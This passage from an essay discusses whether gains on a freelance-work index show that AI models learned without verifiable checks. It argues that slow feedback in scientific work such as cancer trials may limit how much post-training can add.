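The index also can't show that models learned this work without checks. A program can test whether a file opens, a drawing has the right dimensions or a website's links work, and developers can pay experts to grade the rest. Better pretraining could explain part of the rise, since people have written a lot about how to do freelance work.

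Freelance projects also have a clear request and a finished product that someone can judge within hours, but much scientific work doesn't. If a check takes ten seconds, one computer can run 8,640 in a day, while a cancer trial can take years to show whether a single treatment works. A model can learn to write better trial plans from human examples and expert grades, but it can't practice on thousands of completed trials unless a simulation predicts their results accurately. In fields like this, Marcus's objection is still a serious one, and the speed of progress may depend more on how quickly people can run experiments than on how much post-training can add.
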